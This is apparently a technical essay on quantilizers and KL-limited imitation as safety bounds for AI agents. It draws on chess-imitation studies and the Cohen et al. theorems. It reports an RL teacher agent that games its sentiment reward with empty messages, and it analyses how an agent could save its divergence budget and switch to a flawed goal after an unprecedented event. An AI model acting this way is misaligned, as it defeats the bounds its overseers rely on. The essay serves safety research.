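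| Exaggerations so far | Chance that the writer is a habitual exaggerator | Base probability that the next message exaggerates | Quantilizer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% | 22% |
| 1 | 8% | 17% | 33% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% | 92% |
| 3 | 88% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 98.5% | 89% | 100% |

After three exaggerations the agent exaggerates every time. Selection contributes little by then, because the base is already predicting what a habitual exaggerator would say. Ten exaggerations in a row occur in 0.35% of conversations under the base and in 6.6% under the quantilizer. A 0.5-quantilizer over whole conversations would produce them in at most 0.7% of conversations.

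In this example, some people really do write such conversations. When nobody does, per-step selection compares the agent with a person who doesn't exist.

### When one action is nearly certain

An objection from forum discussions of quantilizers is that a very good predictor might assign almost all the probability to one human action, leaving the quantilizer nothing to select from. A worse predictor would leave more options, but the extra ones would reflect its errors rather than anything the human might do.

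One reply is that many human choices depend on what the person happened to think of. The designer could ask what the person would do if the options came in a different order, if the room were slightly colder, or if a random word had just come to mind, and build the base distribution from the answers. This can go wrong when the change matters to the decision, such as a colder room when the person is deciding whether to wear a jacket. Another proposal is to ignore what a human would do and weight actions by how little impact they have.

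The objection is strongest for small units. Suppose the predictor gives one action a probability of 99% at every step. A 0.5-quantilizer applied at each step must take that action at least 98% of the time. But over 1,000 steps, the human takes the most predictable action at every step in only about one in 23,000 tasks, so whole trajectories still vary widely.

The effect of selecting over trajectories depends on where the remaining 1% comes from. If the human's actions do vary, the quantilizer chooses among human ways of doing the task. If the human would always take the predictable action and the 1% is the predictor's uncertainty, a typical trajectory contains ten actions the human would never take, and the quantilizer picks the trajectories where these mistakes score highest.

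*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) points out that a language model's training data come from a group of people rather than one person. The model's output would therefore vary even if each person were perfectly predictable, because it could be imitating any of them. This additional variety gives a quantilizer more to choose from, but a long output can also combine the habits of many people in a way that no single person would.

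### Common moves, uncommon games

Chess is a good example because a rating measures the strength of a whole series of moves. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on the written moves of online chess games, limiting each model to games by players rated below a ceiling of 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always picks the most likely next character, the models with ceilings of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 (one passage puts the weaker model nearer 1450). On the similar Elo scale, a player rated 500 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 95%.

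Zhang and colleagues explain the gain as a majority vote. They prove that if every expert is equally likely to have produced each example, a model that samples at its original probabilities can't do better on average than the best expert. At a low temperature, the model picks the move that most players favour, which removes mistakes that only a few would make. If each player blunders on 5% of moves, but on different ones, ordinary sampling gets through 40 moves without a blunder 13% of the time, while always picking the majority move avoids every blunder.

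Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because its training data were less varied, and they did find less variety in the moves of the higher-rated groups.

Each move in such a game is a common human move, but weak players probably seldom produce the whole game. This is an inference from the large rating gap of 500 points, because Zhang and colleagues did not measure the probability of whole games. If the most common move has a base probability of 40% each time, always choosing it makes each move 2.5 times as likely and a sequence of 40 moves about 8 × 10^15 times as likely.

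The vote helps only when people make different mistakes. Abreu and colleagues tested this with made-up facts and 100 simulated experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest. A model trained on their writing got over 80% of the facts right when it always chose the likeliest answer. When it sampled at temperature 1, it did about as well as a single expert. They note that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A system that follows the majority at every step would repeat a shared misconception more consistently than any one person does.

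A model can also reproduce individual moves well without reproducing strong play. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model that learned from 91 million human games and adjusts its play to the opponent's rating. Its top choice matched the human move 55.7% of the time. Sampling at temperature 1, it performed at a rating of 1134 against players rated 1100, but only 2136 against players rated 2500. Adding a search through possible continuations raised its performance against the stronger players to 2528, but barely changed the share of matching moves, which was 55.9%. So two systems can match human moves about equally often and still differ by almost 400 rating points over whole games.

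More recently, *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) compares complete games. Hanna modelled eight grandmasters using only their games against other opponents, then had the models play each other. He compared their openings with those of 1,609 real games between the same players, on a scale where 0 means identical frequencies and 1 means no overlap. A generic model of elite play had a distance of 0.55, and the best personalized models 0.44. The small number of real games would by itself produce a distance of about 0.32. The models captured something real about the individual players, because no other way of assigning the eight identities to the players matched as well. But they missed part of how these players play against each other, and Hanna can't tell whether this is due to flaws in the individual models or to something specific to each pair.

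### A base distribution for tasks nobody has recorded

Chess is unusually well recorded, but even with a database of about a billion games to draw on, Zhang and colleagues report that most positions between move 16 and the endgame occur only once in their data. If an agent spends a week moving a company's records, there may be no complete record of a human doing the same task, because people seldom write down every command, every file they read and every idea they dropped. A language model has to base its probability for such a trajectory on shorter and different examples.

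*Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) analyses a simple imitator that counts how often the demonstrators took each action in each state and adds one to every count. With ten possible actions and 100 recorded visits to a state, an action nobody took there gets a probability of 1 in 110. In a state nobody visited, every action gets 1 in 10, including deleting a disk. A 0.5-quantilizer can at most double an action's probability, so it can delete the disk one time in five in that state without breaking its bound.

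A language model generalizes far better than a table of counts, but both have to make predictions in cases their data doesn't cover. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) argues that an optimizer could exploit even an ideal predictor.

Training an imitator makes KL(human‖imitator) small, and a penalty keeps KL(agent‖imitator) small, but KL(agent‖human) can still be infinite. If a human never takes some action and the imitator takes it one time in a million, the agent can take it equally often without increasing its penalty, which makes KL(agent‖human) infinite. A bound on the ratio of the agent's probabilities to the imitator's has the same weakness. The agent's ratio to the human is its ratio to the imitator multiplied by the imitator's ratio to the human, and that second ratio is infinite for such an action.

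### What an unprecedented event makes possible

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem concerns an imitator that averages the predictions of all computer programs that could have produced the human's behaviour. A program of length L bits starts with a weight of 2^(−L), so shorter programs count for more, and each program then gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the data. An agent maximizes a utility U, subject to a limit on its KL divergence from this imitator over the rest of its life.

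Let E be an event that has never happened before. The theorem states that once E occurs, some policy gets as close as desired to the best possible utility while its total KL divergence stays below a fixed limit. Apart from a constant factor, the limit is

Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(target) + d.

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a given object, the target describes how much utility the policy should reach, and d is a constant. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent will keep acting. If the utility is flawed, a near-optimal policy may be what the designer wanted the KL limit to prevent.

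The proof modifies every program in the mixture. Take a program that predicts the human well, and write a new one that behaves identically until E happens and then switches to pursuing U. The additional instructions take at most Δ bits, so the new program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Since E has never happened, both programs have made the same predictions so far, and no amount of past data can separate them. Programs that switch therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight when E occurs. For every possible future course of action a,

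imitator(a) > 2^(−Δ) · optimizer(a),

where "optimizer" is the near-optimal policy.

This is a ratio bound, with 2^Δ in place of 1/q. If q is 2^(−Δ) or smaller, a policy that pursues the flawed utility without restraint satisfies the quantilizer's 1/q bound on the whole remaining trajectory. With a larger q, the bound still limits how often an agent can switch to that policy, and much more tightly than a limit on KL divergence does. Suppose Δ is 30 and the imitator gives the switch the minimum weight, about one in a billion. An agent limited to a KL divergence of 10 nats can switch in about half of trajectories. If no trajectory may become more than e^10 (about 22,000) times as likely, the agent can switch in at most about one trajectory in 49,000. A 0.01-quantilizer over trajectories can switch in at most about one in ten million. These limits would be looser if the imitator gave the switch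 more than the minimum weight.

Selection at each step gives much less protection. Suppose the switching programs always predict option A, while the others predict A half the time. Each time the agent takes A, the odds in favour of the switching programs double. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks A highest takes it at every step. After 30 steps the odds are even, and the imitator gives A a probability of 75%. After 40 steps, it gives A more than 99.9%. The quantilizer never makes a step more than twice as likely as it is under the base, but its own choices shift the base towards predicting A.

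More training data helps very little. As the record grows, the simplest event that hasn't happened yet becomes harder to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that its complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. An agent can also save its KL budget by imitating the human until a suitable event occurs.

No computer can run the theorem's ideal imitator, and nobody knows Δ for a real language model or task. The theorem shows only that a suitable policy exists, so an agent would still have to find it. The theorem's practical importance depends on whether trained networks assign some probability to simple but inhuman behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

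### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested this with Mixtral, an open language model. One copy played a student, and an agent built on the same model played a teacher. A separate sentiment model scored how positive the student's replies were, from 0 to 1, and this score was the agent's reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, and the agent had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. The student then sent empty replies too, each of which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. It used much of its 20 nats on the first few empty messages. After that, staying silent used few nats, because Mixtral predicted that a silent conversation would stay silent. With 10 nats, the agent had moderate success with the same strategy.

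A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly fails to answer remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the human data than from the model trained on them. GPT-3.5, used as a judge, rated the original model above the 10-nat agent in 85% of comparisons and above the 20-nat agent in 89%.

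Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total budget fixed halved the budget per token, but the share of empty messages stayed about the same for the 10-nat agent and rose for the 20-nat agent. A small average departure per token is therefore little reassurance if the agent can use the whole budget early.

The evidence is fairly thin. Cohen and colleagues did three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, and they discarded one of the four because the agent had learned much less than the others. They also say the experiment doesn't confirm that near-optimal behaviour is simple in general, since silence happened to be both simple and well rewarded. But it does show the drift from the sales example in a trained model, where a few unusual messages made an unusual conversation the expected one.

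### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over programs with a minimum. The imitator keeps a set of models that still fit the human's behaviour reasonably well, and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. With the remaining probability, the imitator stops and asks a human.

| Action | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Cautious imitator |
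|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive the file | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Rename the file | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Delete the file | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a human | – | – | – | 0.20 |

If a correct model of the human is in the set, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human does. Cohen and colleagues prove that a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is then also a limit on KL divergence from the human. The ratio bound carries over too. If an agent makes no behaviour more than 1/q times as likely as the imitator does, it makes none more than 1/q times as likely as the human does, even after an unprecedented event.

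The drawback is that questions interrupt the writing. If the models disagree enough to leave a 2% chance of asking at every token, the chance of finishing 1,000 tokens without a question is about one in 600 million. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved earlier that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite sum, so questions eventually become rare, but this may take a long time. A probability of 1/√t at step t meets this condition and would still mean about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

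Nobody yet knows how to build this imitator efficiently. Several separately trained models could stand in for the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover every relevant possibility.

### Whether imitation gets worse over long tasks

Even without an optimizer, an imitator may depart further from the human as a task goes on. One mistake takes it into a situation the demonstrations don't cover, and it makes more mistakes there. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* credits this classic argument to Ross and Bagnell (2010) and Rajaraman and colleagues (2020). Suppose the imitator goes wrong with probability 0.0001 at each step and never recovers. On average, it then spends about half a step off course in a 100-step task and about 48 steps, nearly 100 times as many, in a 1,000-step task.

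Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, summarize the later theory. With n demonstrations of H steps each, analyses that count only whether each action is right or wrong give a loss of order H²/n. Foster and colleagues (2024) instead studied training by log-likelihood, which is how language models learn to predict text. For a human who always does the same thing in the same situation, their bound is of order

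H log|Π|/n,

where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For a human who varies, it is H√(log|Π|/n). A perfect run over H steps can earn at most H, so as a share of the total, neither bound grows with the length of the task.

The loss then depends heavily on |Π|, the number of candidate policies. If the imitator has to learn a separate rule for every step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H, and the loss is again quadratic in H. A language model uses the same weights at every step, so the optimistic result is more likely to apply. But n counts complete demonstrations, and there may be very few for a task that takes weeks. The result also assumes that one of the candidate policies matches the human exactly.

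How quickly an imitator's errors grow also depends on the environment. Cao and Xie study imitators that round continuous movements, such as those of a robot arm, to a fixed set of values. The errors from rounding grow only polynomially with the length of the task if the environment damps small deviations and the policy is smooth in a rather strong sense. With the more familiar kind of smoothness, they can grow exponentially. For a language agent, a misspelt word in a draft is probably like a deviation that dies out, unlike an overwritten file.

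All these results describe an imitator acting by itself, and a good imitator can still be a poor base for a quantilizer. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* proves that KL(human‖imitator) over a whole trajectory falls in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations and grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Suppose this divergence is only 0.01 nats. In 1% of tasks, the imitator could still do something the human never does, and a 0.01-quantilizer could then do it every time. If a task ten times as long has a divergence of 0.1 nats, the imitator could do it in nearly 10% of tasks, and even a 0.1-quantilizer could do it almost every time.

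### A base that reinforcement learning has changed

So far the base distribution has been a model that predicts human behaviour. Developers usually train agents further by reinforcement learning, and the resulting model predicts what earns reward. If a designer used the silent teacher as the base distribution, a 0.1-quantilizer would produce mostly silent lessons and still satisfy its bound.

A capable agent may be very far from the original predictive model. If reinforcement learning moves the agent by only 0.001 nats per token, the total divergence over a 100,000-token task is 100 nats, or a factor of about 10^43. If the designer went back to measuring ratios from the original model, a limit of 10 or 100 would then exclude nearly everything the trained agent does well.

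Taylor's theorem requires only a base whose average harm is acceptable, so the base doesn't have to be human. A designer could use the trained agent as the base and estimate its harm from experience. If people reviewed 10,000 complete runs and found no disaster, they could be 95% confident that the agent causes a disaster in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 runs. A 0.1-quantilizer over the same kind of runs would then cause a disaster in fewer than about 3 in 1,000. This estimate applies only to tasks like those in the reviewed runs and to harms that the reviewers could recognize.
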